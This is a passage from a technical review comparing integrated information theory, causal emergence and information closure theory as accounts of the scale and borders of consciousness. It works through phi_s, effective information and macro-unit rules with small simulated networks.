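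Each cut has to be made in one direction because a unit might receive signals from a system without sending any back. Cutting its connections in both directions would cause a loss, so the unit would seem to belong to the system. Cutting only its outputs causes no loss, so φ_s is zero and the unit can't be part of the system.

The two-unit version of the four-state system can now be finished. In state A both units are off, and an off unit stays off whatever the other one does. Cutting a connection makes no difference, so φ_s is zero. In state D each unit stays on only because the other is on as well, and φ_s is 2 ibits. (All the cuts tie per connection, and the IIT 4.0 rule for ties is to use the cut with the largest total loss.)

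Weak connections between strong groups are fault lines, and they reduce φ_s even when the system as a whole has strong effects on itself. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues compared three networks, each with four noisy units. In a symmetrical ring with no fault line, φ_s was 48 per cent of the intrinsic information. It was 21 per cent in a network of two tight pairs with weak links between them, and 10 per cent where one unit had only weak links to the other three.

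### Complexes and the exclusion postulate

A set of units is a complex if its φ_s is higher than that of every other set that shares a unit with it. These sets include its subsets, larger sets that contain it, and sets that partly overlap it. X alone has a φ_s of zero because its next state depends on Y and not on itself, and the same is true of Y. The pair has a φ_s of 0.49, so it is a complex.

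Background units, which are those outside a candidate set, can help the units inside it affect one another, but they add no causal power of their own to the score. The calculation of effects keeps background units in their current state, while the calculation of causes estimates their past state from the current state of all units, inside and outside the set.

A network of eight noisy units in *System Integrated Information* shows the whole search. Five units form a symmetrical cluster with strong links in a loop, one unit acts mainly on itself, and the last two act mainly on each other but are very noisy. All the links between these groups are weak. The search divides the network into three complexes:

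| Complex | φ_s (ibits) |
|---|---|
| The unit that acts on itself | 0.49 |
| The cluster of five | 0.12 |
| The noisy pair | 0.06 |

Any four units of the cluster score less than all five, because removing one breaks the loop and leaves a fault line. Adding one of the other three units also creates a fault line. The noisy pair is a complex despite its low score, because every overlapping set of units either scores less or shares a unit with a complex already found. According to IIT, all three complexes would be conscious to some degree.

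If two overlapping sets have equal scores, neither is definite, so Marshall, Grasso and colleagues drop both and continue the search with the remaining candidates.

Under the exclusion postulate, four units from the cluster of five cannot form a second conscious system, even though their φ_s is above zero. Choosing the highest score follows from the principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most". IIT treats φ_s as a measure of how much a set of units exists as one thing, so among overlapping candidates only the one with the highest φ_s counts as an entity. Marshall and his co-workers add that allowing overlaps would count the same unit's causal power more than once.

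This principle is more specific than the exclusion axiom it serves, because a rule that picked out one set of units by some other measure would also satisfy the axiom. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends a computational account of consciousness, agrees with IIT that the right grain must depend on the system itself and not on an observer. But it leaves the choice of criterion open, and lists effective information as a candidate alongside integrated information.

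The search covers every possible set, so it doesn't require a prior definition of a system. A review of the theory, *Integrated information theory* (2026), therefore uses the word "patch", since a researcher could in principle apply the procedure to any region of physical matter. In practice, exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of units. Eight units have 255 possible sets, each with many possible cuts, and Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, puts the limit at about a dozen units.

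### Which groups can count as units

The search so far has taken the units as given. Exclusion applies to grain too, so a complex must also score higher than every overlapping system built from larger or smaller units, or from longer or shorter time steps. But if researchers could group units in any way, almost any network might score high at some artificial scale. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues therefore set conditions that a group must meet to count as a single unit.

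A macro unit must have exactly two states. A unit with more states would need internal machinery to distinguish them, and that machinery would add causal power that belongs to a finer scale. Cuts between macro units would never test that power, so it would inflate the score. This restriction is recent, and the January 2023 preprint of IIT 4.0 still allowed a neuron to have 256 states, one for each number of spikes from 0 to 255. Causal emergence has no such limit, and Hoel's 256-position dial can count as a single cause.

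The group's φ_s, calculated as if the group were a candidate system, must also be above zero and higher than that of any system that could be built from its parts. Marshall and his co-workers call such a group "maximally irreducible within".

They illustrate the rule with four units arranged in a square, all of them off. A unit whose inputs are all off has a 5 per cent chance of turning on at the next step. That chance rises by 5 percentage points if the unit itself is on, and by 60 points if its horizontal neighbour is on. The question is whether the two units in each vertical pair can count as one macro unit. The answer depends on the strength of the vertical connection:

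| Added chance of turning on if the vertical neighbour is on | φ_s of each vertical pair | Can the pair be a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| 1 percentage point | 0.005 | No |
| 25 percentage points | Higher than either unit alone | Yes |

Each unit on its own has a φ_s of 0.024 when there is no vertical connection. The weakly connected pair scores 0.005, so it is not completely reducible, but it is less irreducible than either of its members. The rule therefore doesn't count it as a unit, even though a researcher can describe it as one object. The strongly connected pair passes the test, but this only makes it a candidate. A system of two such pairs would still need a higher φ_s than every overlapping system to be a complex.

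This rule excludes some of the best-known examples of causal emergence. In the six-unit ring from 2013, treating each pair as one unit raised EI, but the units in a pair act only on the next pair, not on each other. Each pair therefore has a φ_s of zero and can't be a unit in IIT. Grouping units that have the same effects can raise EI even if they don't affect one another, but IIT requires that they do before they can count as one unit.

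A macro unit doesn't need to have a higher φ_s than the larger sets that contain it. If this were required, every macro unit would be a complex in its own right and could never be part of a larger conscious system. A neuron inside a conscious brain, for example, should have a lower φ_s than the system it belongs to.

The next step is to decide which joint states of the parts count as "on" for the macro unit. Two on/off parts have four joint states, which can be sorted into "on" and "off" in 16 ways. Two of these put every state in the same class, so 14 remain. With four parts, 65,534 remain. The theory selects the sorting that gives the whole complex the highest φ_s. The possible sortings include coarse-graining, where the macro state depends on how many parts are on, and black-boxing, where it depends only on the state of an output.

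A macro unit can also span several time steps, so that its current state depends on the last few states of its parts and sometimes on their order. Marshall and his co-workers describe a unit built in two stages. An intermediate unit spans four of the finest steps, and the macro unit spans two updates of the intermediate unit, or eight steps in all. This eight-step window slides forward one step at a time, so the macro unit's state can change at any step.

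No microscale unit may contribute its causal power twice, so two macro units can't share a part, and a background unit can carry signals for only one macro unit. For the same reason, a part of one macro unit can't relay another's influence. If one macro unit affects another only through a part of a third, the calculation replaces that indirect route with noise.

Under these rules, a researcher can derive the macro units' table from the microscale table, much as in causal emergence, and then calculate φ_s as before, with the macro units in place of X and Y. In the three small simulated systems that Marshall and his colleagues tested, φ_s was higher for macro units than for the units they were built from.

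Nobody can carry out this procedure for a brain, since it requires the complete transition table at the finest scale. Marshall and his co-workers present the rules as a guide to which units are plausible. The rules don't require macro units to be ones that neuroscientists recognise. The researchers call units such as synapses and ion channels "extrinsic" when they are useful for understanding how the brain works but are not at the winning grain.

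### Intrinsic differentiation

Until 2025 a perfectly deterministic system could have a very high φ_s. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argued in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025; journal version April 2026) that such a system should have a φ_s of zero.

Mayner and colleagues start from a single unit that always copies its own last state. An experimenter who sets it to each state in turn finds that its present state makes a difference to its next one. But if nobody interferes, a unit that is on stays on. They argue that it can't make a difference to itself because it never has an alternative.

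They therefore added a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, which measures how far a system leaves alternatives open to itself:

differentiation = −log₂ P(effect | state)

This is zero if the effect is certain and grows as the effect becomes less probable. A matching formula covers the cause. The older measure, the product of selectivity and the logarithm, is now called intrinsic specification. A system's φ_s can't exceed either quantity on the cause or effect side, and it is still limited by the loss across the minimum partition.

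The single-unit case needs no cuts, because one unit has no parts. Suppose the unit keeps its current state with probability p, which is at least one half, and switches otherwise. By chance, each state has a probability of one half. Specification is then p log₂(2p), differentiation is −log₂ p, and φ_s is whichever is smaller:

| p | Specification | Differentiation | φ_s | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
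| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.158 | 0.029 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.179 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Specification rises with p and differentiation falls, so φ_s is highest where the two are equal. Setting p log₂(2p) equal to −log₂ p gives log₂ p = −p / (1 + p), which holds when p is about 0.744. The peak is therefore 0.427 ibits, for a unit that changes state about a quarter of the time.

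The EI column shows how much the two theories now differ. In causal emergence, noise always weakens the causal relations in a system like this one, and the best possible unit is fully reliable, whereas in IIT a system now needs some noise to exist as an entity. For example, the grouped description of the four-state system scores highest in both versions of Hoel's theory, but it would have a φ_s of zero as a unit in IIT because each macrostate always leads to itself.

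The new requirement barely lowers φ_s in moderately noisy systems. For the X and Y system, the probability of the effect is 0.72, so differentiation is 0.474 ibits and φ_s falls only from 0.488 to 0.474. If the two connections were 99 and 98 per cent reliable, however, φ_s would fall from 0.94 to 0.04. Mayner and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-unit network from the 2023 statement of IIT 4.0. They varied a parameter that makes the units more deterministic as it rises, and differentiation limited φ_s only once the parameter exceeded about 2.8. The original example used a value of 4, so the new requirement lowers its φ_s.

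Larger systems can have more of both quantities. Mayner and colleagues considered systems in which one next state has probability p and the others share the rest equally. With six units, φ_s can be at most 1.54 ibits, the value their formulas give at a p of about 0.34. At that p, the favoured state is far from certain but over 30 times as probable as any of the 63 alternatives. A large system can therefore have many possible next states and still strongly favour one of them.

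The requirement also affects the choice of scale. Grouping units often removes noise, which used to be an advantage but can now lower the score. The microscale may therefore have the highest score where a macroscale did before. The requirement can also favor longer time steps. Marshall and his co-workers argued that a single unit never gains from a longer step, because its randomness accumulates, but that accumulation can now help. A unit that keeps its state with probability 0.99 over one step does so with probability 0.98 over two, which doubles its differentiation from 0.014 to 0.029 ibits. Mayner and colleagues' examples don't settle whether the rules for macro units would admit a unit stretched over time.

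Differentiation differs somewhat from noise, because it applies to one state, whereas entropy averages over many, and because a macro unit can have alternatives even if its parts are almost deterministic. Many microstates can realise the same macrostate, and they may lead to different outcomes. Changes in the background during a long macro time step can have the same effect. Mayner and colleagues expect that macroscale systems will often have more differentiation than the microscale systems beneath them.

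But in a strictly deterministic world, every set of microscale units would have a φ_s of zero, and a group with a φ_s of zero can't be a macro unit. The admission rules and the differentiation requirement together imply that such a world would contain no complexes at any scale.

The new requirement rules out some systems that were complexes under the 2023 definitions, including rings studied by Mayeux. Each unit in these rings turns on when an odd number of three units, itself and the next two around the ring, are on. Mayeux proved that under the 2023 definitions every such ring of eight or more units is a complex, provided the number of units is not a multiple of three. The whole ring always has a φ_s above 4, and every smaller part has a φ_s below 4. The proof assistant Lean, a program that checks each logical step, verified the result. Mayeux also proved that when every unit is on, Φ grows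 rapidly with the size of the ring, reaching at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ with 40 units. A ring of 40 logic gates would therefore have an immense amount of consciousness under the 2023 definitions. Since the ring is deterministic, the 2025 requirement reduces its φ_s to zero, so it is no longer a complex.

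## What each theory claims about consciousness

Mayeux's results about rings of logic gates are theorems about Φ. Concluding from them that a ring with an enormous Φ would be intensely conscious requires a further claim linking Φ to experience, which is the central claim of IIT's proponents. Causal emergence includes no claim about experience, so anyone who uses it as an account of consciousness has to add one.

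### IIT's identity claim

According to IIT, an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a complex in its present state. The complex is a physical thing, such as a set of neurons, some firing and others silent. Its cause-effect structure is everything that its units, alone and in combination, specify about one another's past and future. Albantakis and her colleagues identify the experience with this structure, not with the neurons.

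The structure is made up of distinctions and relations. A distinction is a subset of the units, together with the cause and the effect it specifies inside the complex. A relation is an overlap between causes or effects that concern the same units in the same states. Each distinction and relation has its own integrated information, and Φ is the total.

In the system where X and Y copy each other imperfectly and both are on, X specifies "Y on" as both its cause and its effect, and Y specifies "X on" in the same way. The pair adds no third distinction, because X and Y together specify only what they already specify separately. The structure therefore consists of two distinctions, each overlapping only with itself. If the pair is a complex, IIT implies that it has an experience whose content matches this structure exactly. For a person who sees a white wall to the left of a bed, IIT's proponents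 have to match the whiteness, the wall and the "left of" to parts of the person's structure, leaving nothing in the experience or the structure unmatched.

"Consciousness is integrated information" is therefore a loose summary, since φ_s and Φ are only numbers and the experience is the structure itself.

The identity implies that if the winning units in someone's brain are minicolumns, there is no experience at the scale of neurons, not even a faint one, although the neurons inside the minicolumns still fire and affect one another. If a different set of neurons fired but every minicolumn stayed in the same state, and nothing outside the complex changed, the person's experience would be the same. Other parts of the brain could change the complex's state, but they would not contribute directly to the experience.

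Under the 2023 definitions, whether a system is conscious also depends on its present state. The pair of units that each turn on only if both were on would be conscious when both are on and unconscious when both are off, even though its wiring is the same. In 2004, Tononi had instead described consciousness as a capacity to integrate information, which a system has whatever its state.

IIT's proponents want a theory that equates experience with a physical system's cause-effect structure, because correlations between consciousness and brain activity don't settle the difficult cases. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out that the brain activity that accompanies consciousness in healthy adults is of little help in judging patients with a few surviving islands of cortex, preterm infants, other species or machines. They argue that these cases require a theory that says what experience is and what kind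 of physical system can have it.

### What Hoel has claimed

Hoel's main papers on causal emergence contain no comparable claim about consciousness. In 2017 Hoel proposed that researchers measure effective information (EI) in increasingly large groups of neurons to find the scale in the cortex where it is highest. He wanted to settle whether brain circuits work neuron by neuron or in ensembles, and thought that experimenters should then concentrate on the scale with the highest EI. His proposal was advice about research and did not identify the scale at which experience occurs.

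A theory of consciousness would need a scale that belongs to the system and not to the scientist, and the same paper does touch on this. Critics might object that the best scale depends on which interventions an experimenter chooses. Hoel answered that nature may drive a system with regular inputs that resemble an experimenter's interventions, so that some systems are naturally macroscale. But that scale would depend on the system's surroundings, whereas IIT's grain is supposed to depend on how the system affects itself.

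Closer To Truth nonetheless attributes to Hoel the view that experience occurs at the level where causal emergence peaks. It presents two sentences expressing this view as quotations, citing the 2017 paper for both and his 2023 book for one. Neither sentence appears in the preprint of the 2017 paper. In 2017, Quanta Magazine more cautiously listed consciousness among the mysteries that causal emergence might help to explain if the theory proved correct.

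Hoel's 2023 book, *The World Behind the World*, is about consciousness, but he uses causal emergence in it for a different purpose. In his summary of the book, he wrote that "there is no well-supported theory of consciousness". He contrasts an extrinsic perspective, which explains things by mechanism, with an intrinsic one, which covers thoughts and feelings, and suspects that science may never fully reconcile them. In his newsletter, he describes a scientific theory of consciousness as "a Gödel sentence written in the language of empiricism", referring to Kurt Gödel's proof that some statements in a formal system of mathematics can be neither proved nor refuted within it. He suggests the difficulty is that a science of consciousness is science examining the scientists, but says this is a worry he can't prove.

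Hoel uses causal emergence in the book's argument for free will. Someone might object that your atoms moved your arm and you didn't. Hoel replies that if the brain is causally emergent, which he thinks quite possible, the atoms don't properly account for the causation. Turing Church's *The World Behind the World, by Erik Hoel* (2023), a sympathetic review, explains that in his view the states of a macroscale reduce to the microscale without loss but its causation does not. This would give a person's decisions a causal role, but it wouldn't settle whether or where the person feels anything.

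The 2025 theory papers define emergence without reference to experience, and Hoel presents this as an advantage. *Causal Emergence 2.0* notes that IIT can justify weighting all states equally by appeal to the system's own perspective, but only for those who accept IIT's analysis of consciousness. Hoel wanted a theory that didn't depend on that analysis. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he blamed the 2013 theory's choice of a single scale on habits that he, Tononi and Albantakis had picked up from IIT. Causal emergence, he wrote, "isn't beholden to the same axioms as IIT".

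Jansma and Hoel do mention consciousness once, when discussing applications. They propose that human freedom requires the scale of psychology, or of the brain activity that correlates with consciousness, to contribute significantly to the brain's causal workings, and they worry that brain implants could disturb this. On this proposal, psychologists and neuroscientists identify the scale of the mind by other means, and researchers then use causal emergence to check whether that scale has any causal influence. Using causal emergence to locate experience would reverse this reasoning.

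In December 2025 Hoel moved further away, in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. He starts from a dilemma that he and Johannes Kleiner had described. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions, based on a system's inner workings, with what the system reports or does. If someone can change the workings without changing the reports, some version of the system will contradict the theory. If the predictions can never differ from the reports, no experiment can count against the theory. Hoel proposes to avoid the dilemma by basing a theory on continual learning, which he explicitly contrasts with basing it on causal structure, as IIT does. An account that put experience at the scale with the highest EI would also be based on causal structure, so it would face the same objection.

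### Adding the missing premise

The rival to IIT is therefore a position that others can build from Hoel's mathematics, rather than his settled view. The premise it needs can take several forms.

The simplest claim is that experience occurs at the scale with the highest effective information (EI). In a four-state system where A, B and C lead to one another at random and D leads to itself, that scale has two states, "A, B or C" and "D". The system could then have only two experiences, and its experience would not change when it moved from A to B.

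The 2025 score makes it harder to say which scale has the experience, because three scales contribute to it. If experience belongs to the largest contributor, the top scale leads the microscale by only about 0.01, and a small change in the transition probabilities could move the experience to another scale. If experience belongs to every contributing scale, the system has either three experiences or one spread over three scales, and the theory has no rule for deciding between these. A defender could also say that experience belongs to the scale with the highest total score, which is again the top one. This gives the same answer as the 2013 theory in this case, but it abandons the idea that made the 2025 theory new.

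### Information closure theory

Acer Chang, Martin Biehl, Yen Yu and Ryota Kanai, researchers at the Tokyo company Araya, proposed a theory that ties consciousness directly to coarse-grained scales. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (2020) begins with a neuron in the brain of a woman called Alice. The neuron helps to move her hand towards a cup but has no access to her intention, and Alice has no access to the neuron's voltage. She also doesn't directly experience larger processes, such as the exchanges between people that she takes part in. Chang and colleagues call the task of explaining this the scale problem of consciousness.

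Their answer uses mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one thing carries about another. A process is informationally closed if its own present state already contains everything that could help to predict its next state. The leftover, which they call information flow, is then zero:

flow = I(next state; environment now | own state now)

Closure alone is too easy, since a process with no connection to the world is also closed. The process must carry information about its environment as well. Their measure of non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) is

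NTIC = I(next state; environment now) − flow

"Information Closure Theory of Consciousness" proposes that a process is conscious if and only if it is informationally closed with respect to everything else, including its own microscale, and its non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) is above zero. In this theory, the content of the experience is the process's state, and the level of consciousness is the process's NTIC.

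Imagine a door that is equally likely to be open or shut and then never moves, along with a single unit that has two states. The definitions give these results for three kinds of unit:

| Unit | I(next state; door), bits | Flow, bits | NTIC, bits | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an accurate record of the door | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Keeps a state unrelated to the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
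| Checks the door afresh each time, 90 per cent accurately | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.32 | No, because it is not closed |

The third unit is like a reflex. Chang and colleagues argue that reflexes are unconscious because the world drives them from moment to moment. They argue the same about the visual guesses of people with blindsight, who can respond to objects they report not seeing. The first unit shows that, under the definition, one bit of reliable memory is enough for some consciousness.

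Coarse-graining matters because neurons are noisy, which makes closure hard to achieve at their scale. The average firing rate of a population is much steadier, so it can come closer to being predictable from its own past. But if a process at the scale of single neurons happened to be closed, it would be conscious without coarse-graining. Chang and colleagues also argue that NTIC must peak at an intermediate scale, because it is zero both for the whole universe, which has no environment, and for a process with only one state. The universe has zero NTIC because it includes everything, not because it is described in fine detail. A brain described neuron by neuron still has an environment, so this second argument does not rule out high NTIC at that scale. The claim about scale therefore depends on the argument from noise.

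Unlike IIT, the theory allows several conscious processes at different scales of one brain. The two theories also differ on what would happen if a surgeon cut a densely connected network in half. IIT would predict two conscious systems, as long as the units in each half still interacted strongly. Chang and colleagues think the cut might destroy closure and leave both halves unconscious, though they call this prediction premature.

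The theory's proponents acknowledge three gaps. If two separate processes each qualify, the pair also qualifies as one process, so the theory doesn't determine whether there are two minds, one or three. The same process can also have more than one environment, depending on where a researcher draws the line around the system. Finally, closure isn't a causal notion, because a system that perfectly copies another closed process is itself closed, even though its past states have no effect on its future.

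Chang and colleagues suggest that causal emergence may help find the right coarse-grainings, but the two theories can disagree. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel objects that closure shows only that a macroscale is a valid description, not that it adds causal strength. He also objects to basing a theory of emergence on mutual information in observed data, because its value depends on how varied the observed states are. If the door in the example had always been open, the first unit's NTIC would be zero instead of 1 bit, even though its mechanism would be the same.

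Researchers can use closure, like causal emergence, without making any claim about consciousness. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), for example, calls a level of any system emergent if knowing the microscale doesn't improve predictions of that level's future. Other papers do address consciousness. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2021), in *What it is like to be a bit*, propose splitting integrated information into different kinds, and argue that whether a system's consciousness is emergent depends on the mix of these kinds. Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Emergence of Consciousness through Learned Multiscale Neural Dynamics in Mice*, look for a connection between causal emergence and consciousness in mouse brain activity.

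### The accounts side by side

In the table, "causal emergence" means Hoel's theory plus the premise that experience belongs to the scale, or scales, where causation is found.

| Question | IIT | Causal emergence with the premise | Information closure theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale or several? | One grain for each complex, though its units can differ in size | One in the 2013 version, usually several in the 2025 version | Any number |
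| Must the system be irreducible to its parts? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the answer depend on the present state? | Yes | No, the score averages over all states | The content does, but the level does not yet |
| Is noise a cost or a requirement? | Both, since 2025 | A cost | A cost |
| Does the theory fix the border? | Yes | No | Only in part |
| Is the measure meant to be experience? | The cause-effect structure is the experience | No, it is a guide to where experience is | The state of the process is the content, and NTIC is the level |

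Two unconnected units show why the second and fifth rows matter. Each unit keeps its state 90 per cent of the time. Under IIT, they are two complexes with a φ_s of 0.15 each, and the pair scores zero because cutting between the units changes nothing. Each unit has an EI of 0.53 bits, and the pair has 1.06. If researchers chose borders by EI, they would always include another such unit, however far away it was. The 2025 score is 0.53 for either unit and for the pair, so it gives no reason to prefer one border to the other.

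A more modest proposal would use causal emergence only to choose the scale and take the border from elsewhere. IIT could supply both the border and the identity claim. The only change to IIT would then be to choose the grain by EI instead of φ_s. This would remove several of the disagreements in the table, but it could still place experience at a different scale than IIT does.

The two measures differ most clearly over timescale, which matters because IIT is meant to explain why a moment of experience lasts as long as it does. For the unit that keeps its state with probability 0.99 at each step, EI is highest for single steps, at 0.92 bits, and falls to about 0.18 bits when 35 steps count as one. Meanwhile, φ_s rises from 0.014 to about 0.42 ibits, close to the highest value a single unit can have. If IIT's rules for macro units allow a unit of this kind, which its proponents have not settled,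 the two measures favour timescales that differ by a factor of about 35.

The two rules also apply to different candidates. Before comparing any scores, IIT excludes some groupings that score well on EI, such as the pairs in the six-unit ring.

Under the modest version, the chosen scale would still not depend on the present state, so it could change only if the transition table changed. To explain why experience fades in dreamless sleep, a supporter would have to show that sleep alters how the cortex responds to interventions. Under IIT, a change in either the state or the table could be enough by itself.

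Finding the border first brings a further problem, because a border that fits neurons may be wrong for the scale with the highest EI.

The disagreement is sharpest for a universe whose basic physics is fully deterministic and in which no two states lead to the same next state. If experience is found where causation is strongest, it would be found at the finest scale of physics in such a universe, but under the 2025 version of IIT there would be no experience.

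## Evidence from small simulated systems

Researchers can determine exactly whether a system's causal power peaks above the microscale if they have its complete transition table. In practice, these systems are simulated networks, most with fewer than ten on/off units.

### Grouping similar units

In 2016 Hoel, Albantakis, Marshall and Tononi calculated integrated information in four small networks for every on/off coarse-graining their rules allowed. They used Φ from IIT's third version, which measures how much the least damaging cut changes everything that the units, alone and together, specify about one another. Its values are on a different scale from those of φ_s in the current version.

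The first was the network of four unreliable units from the 2013 paper on effective information (EI). The units form two pairs, and each unit responds to both members of the other pair. It always turns on if both were on, and otherwise turns on 30 per cent of the time. With all four units off, Φ was 0.11. When each pair counted as one unit, on only if both its members were on, Φ rose to 0.6. A single unit comes on by accident 30 per cent of the time, but both members of a pair do so only 9 per cent of the time, so the state of a pair is much better evidence of the other pair's previous state.

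The second network, also from 2013, was the deterministic six-unit ring. Pairing its units removed degeneracy instead of noise, and Φ rose from 0.19 to 0.83.

The third system had only two units, and here the gain came from grouping time steps. Φ was 0.07 for single steps and 0.01 for two steps taken together but left ungrouped. It reached 0.12 when the two steps were grouped by counting a unit as on if it had been on in at least one of them.

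In the fourth network, which added two loosely attached units to the four noisy ones, the border of the complex changed with the scale. At the microscale, all six units formed one complex with a Φ of 0.17. The search across scales instead found a complex of two macro units with a Φ of 0.6, which covered the original four units and left out the other two. By IIT's standard, fixing the border first using single units would therefore have wrongly included the two loosely attached units.

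The first two results would not hold under IIT's later rules for macro units, because the members of each pair don't act on each other.

### Hiding units inside boxes

Coarse-graining suits units that are more or less alike. In 2018, Marshall and colleagues studied networks whose parts do different jobs. They connected three XOR gates so that each receives the states of the other two after a delay of one step. An XOR gate is on when exactly one of its two inputs was on. Each delay requires a separate unit that copies a state, so the network has nine units, three gates and six copiers. Φ was 0.25 for the nine units and 1.875 when each gate and its two copiers were treated as one black box and two steps were counted as one.

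This network is deterministic, and boxing doesn't reduce its degeneracy. EI is 6 of a possible 9 bits for the nine units and 2 of a possible 3 bits for the three boxes. The Causal Emergence 2.0 score is therefore two-thirds at both scales, so there would be no gain under that theory. Boxing does increase integration. Among the nine units, a single copier can't determine its gate's next state, because the other copier matters just as much, and the weakest cut disturbs only one of the network's causal relations. Among the three boxes, any two jointly determine the next state of the third, these constraints overlap, and every cut disturbs all of them.

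A larger network had 55 NOR gates, which are on only when all their inputs were off. Engineers can build any logical function out of NOR gates, and this network had functions nested inside one another. Marshall and his co-workers found three local peaks, meaning descriptions that score higher than any description one small change away:

| Description | Units | Time steps per update | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
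| NOR gates | 55 | 1 | 0.453 |
| AND and OR gates | 20 | 2 | 0.080 |
| Majority gates | 5 | 4 | 2.333 |

The majority gates score highest because almost every combination of them specifies something that its members don't specify separately. The AND and OR gates are a real level of organisation that an engineer would recognise, but they score lower than the gates beneath them. None of the other groupings that Marshall and his co-workers tried scored above zero. According to IIT, only the highest peak could be conscious, but the team recommends that scientists study all the peaks as natural levels. This recommendation is close to Hoel's later proposal that several scales can count.

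One example is a model of how fission yeast divides, with eight on/off units that stand for proteins and a ninth that starts the cycle. Of the 124,176 ways of boxing the eight units that were tested, 278 (0.22 per cent) had a Φ above zero in an average state of the cycle. There were 33 distinct local peaks, most of which came and went as the cycle advanced. The five that lasted throughout were the microscale and four macroscales. A protein called Slp1 was the output of a box in all four macroscales, which suggests that it helps to hold the network together over longer times. Good macroscales were rare in this model, which is a fairer sample than the logic gates because it was not designed to favour a macroscale.

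In 2020 IIT researchers applied black-boxing to a simulated agent that moves left or right in response to two sensors. The agent has 72 small units, and 43 of them make up the three boxes of its internal network. Φ was 0.032 for the 43 units and 0.213 for the three boxes. The researchers also traced the causes of one leftward move back through the small units, step by step. Causal strength peaked at the output units of the boxes, so a method that doesn't use Φ identified the same units as important. The researchers couldn't search every grouping of the 43 units, so another set or scale may have a higher Φ.

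All these calculations cut connections between the smallest units, even when they scored a macroscale, which stopped researchers from hiding a weak link inside a large unit. Marshall and colleagues abandoned this practice in 2026, arguing that if a system exists for itself as a set of macro units, the cuts should fall between those units. The requirement that each unit be irreducible in its own right now prevents weak links from being hidden this way.

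### Macro units under the 2026 rules

The four-unit example of 2026 resembles the noisy network of 2016 with connections added inside each pair. The units sit in a square, and all are off. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being on at the next step. That chance rises by 1 percentage point if the unit itself is on, by 10 points if its horizontal neighbour is on, and by 80 points if both units of the other pair are on. Among systems built from single units, each horizontal pair had the highest φ_s, at 0.044, while all four units together had 0.020. When each pair was treated as one macro unit, on only if both its parts were on, the system of two macro units had a φ_s of 1.004.

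The eight-unit example uses black boxes. Its two halves mirror each other and roughly copy each other's state. The best set of single units scored 0.135, while a system of two four-unit boxes scored 1.118. The state of each box depended on a single output unit over two steps.

In both cases, Marshall and his co-workers tried one promising on/off rule rather than every possible one, so the macro figures are minimums. The gaps are so large that this hardly affects their claim that φ_s can peak at a macroscale. However, their calculations leave out intrinsic differentiation, which matters a great deal.

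### One system under every measure

The smallest of the 2026 examples is simple enough to carry through both theories by hand. It has two units. Each turns on with probability p if both were off, or if only it was on. The probability is p + 0.01 if only the other unit was on, and 1 − p if both were on. At p = 0.05, the number of units that are on changes as follows:

| On now | None on next | One on next | Both on next |
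|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9025 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |
| One | 0.893 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0.095 | 0.9025 |

The first two rows are nearly the same. Having one unit on changes what follows very little, while having both on changes it a lot.

There are three sensible ways to describe the system. The microscale has four states because it tracks which unit is on. Counting the units that are on gives three states: none, one or both. The coarsest description has two states, "both on" and "not both on". The table gives the EI of each description in bits, along with its score in Causal Emergence 2.0, which is the EI divided by the logarithm of the number of states.

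| Description | EI, p = 0.05 | Score, p = 0.05 | EI, p = 0.2 | Score, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.179 |
| Three states | 0.804 | 0.507 | 0.414 | 0.261 |
| Two states | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.330 | 0.330 |

The three-state description has the highest EI at both values of p. Ignoring which unit is on loses no information about effects, since by symmetry the two one-on states have the same effects. Merging "none" with "one" makes the causal relations cleaner still, but it leaves only two states, and this loss of size lowers EI more than the cleaner relations raise it. With more noise, at p = 0.2, the EI of the two-state description even falls below that of the microscale.

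The score without the size factor is highest for the two-state description at both values of p. At p = 0.05, most of the improvement comes from lower degeneracy, which falls from 0.35 at the microscale to 0.18 with three states and to under 0.01 with two. Determinism changes much less, from 0.70 to 0.69 to 0.76. Along the path from four states to two, the microscale contributes 0.354 of the final 0.749, the three-state scale adds 0.153 and the two-state scale adds 0.242.

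Whether the two-state scale counts is less clear. Hoel discards any grouping that misrepresents how the system behaves over time. The three-state grouping passes exactly, but the two-state grouping narrowly fails because the chance of going to "both on" is 0.0025 from "none on" and 0.003 from "one on". Applied strictly, the rule would remove the highest-scoring scale because of a difference of 0.0005. Jansma and Hoel later stopped discarding such groupings, and all three scales then receive credit.

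The tiny difference comes from the extra 0.01, the weak influence that one active unit has on an inactive one. Without it, a unit that is off would behave the same whatever its neighbour did, so the off-off state would have a φ_s of zero and the pair couldn't serve as a macro unit in IIT. But this influence also disqualifies the pair's two-state description under Hoel's strict rule.

### What IIT makes of the same system

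IIT excludes the three-state description because it requires each unit to have exactly two states. The candidates are the two separate units and a single macro unit that combines them.

When both units are off and p = 0.05, the cause side is weaker than the effect side for the separate units. If all past states were equally likely beforehand, the probability that both units were off before, given that both are off now, is 0.335. Replacing each unit's input from the other with noise lowers the probability of "both off" from 0.9025 to 0.893. φ_s is therefore 0.335 × log₂(0.9025 / 0.893), or about 0.005 ibits.

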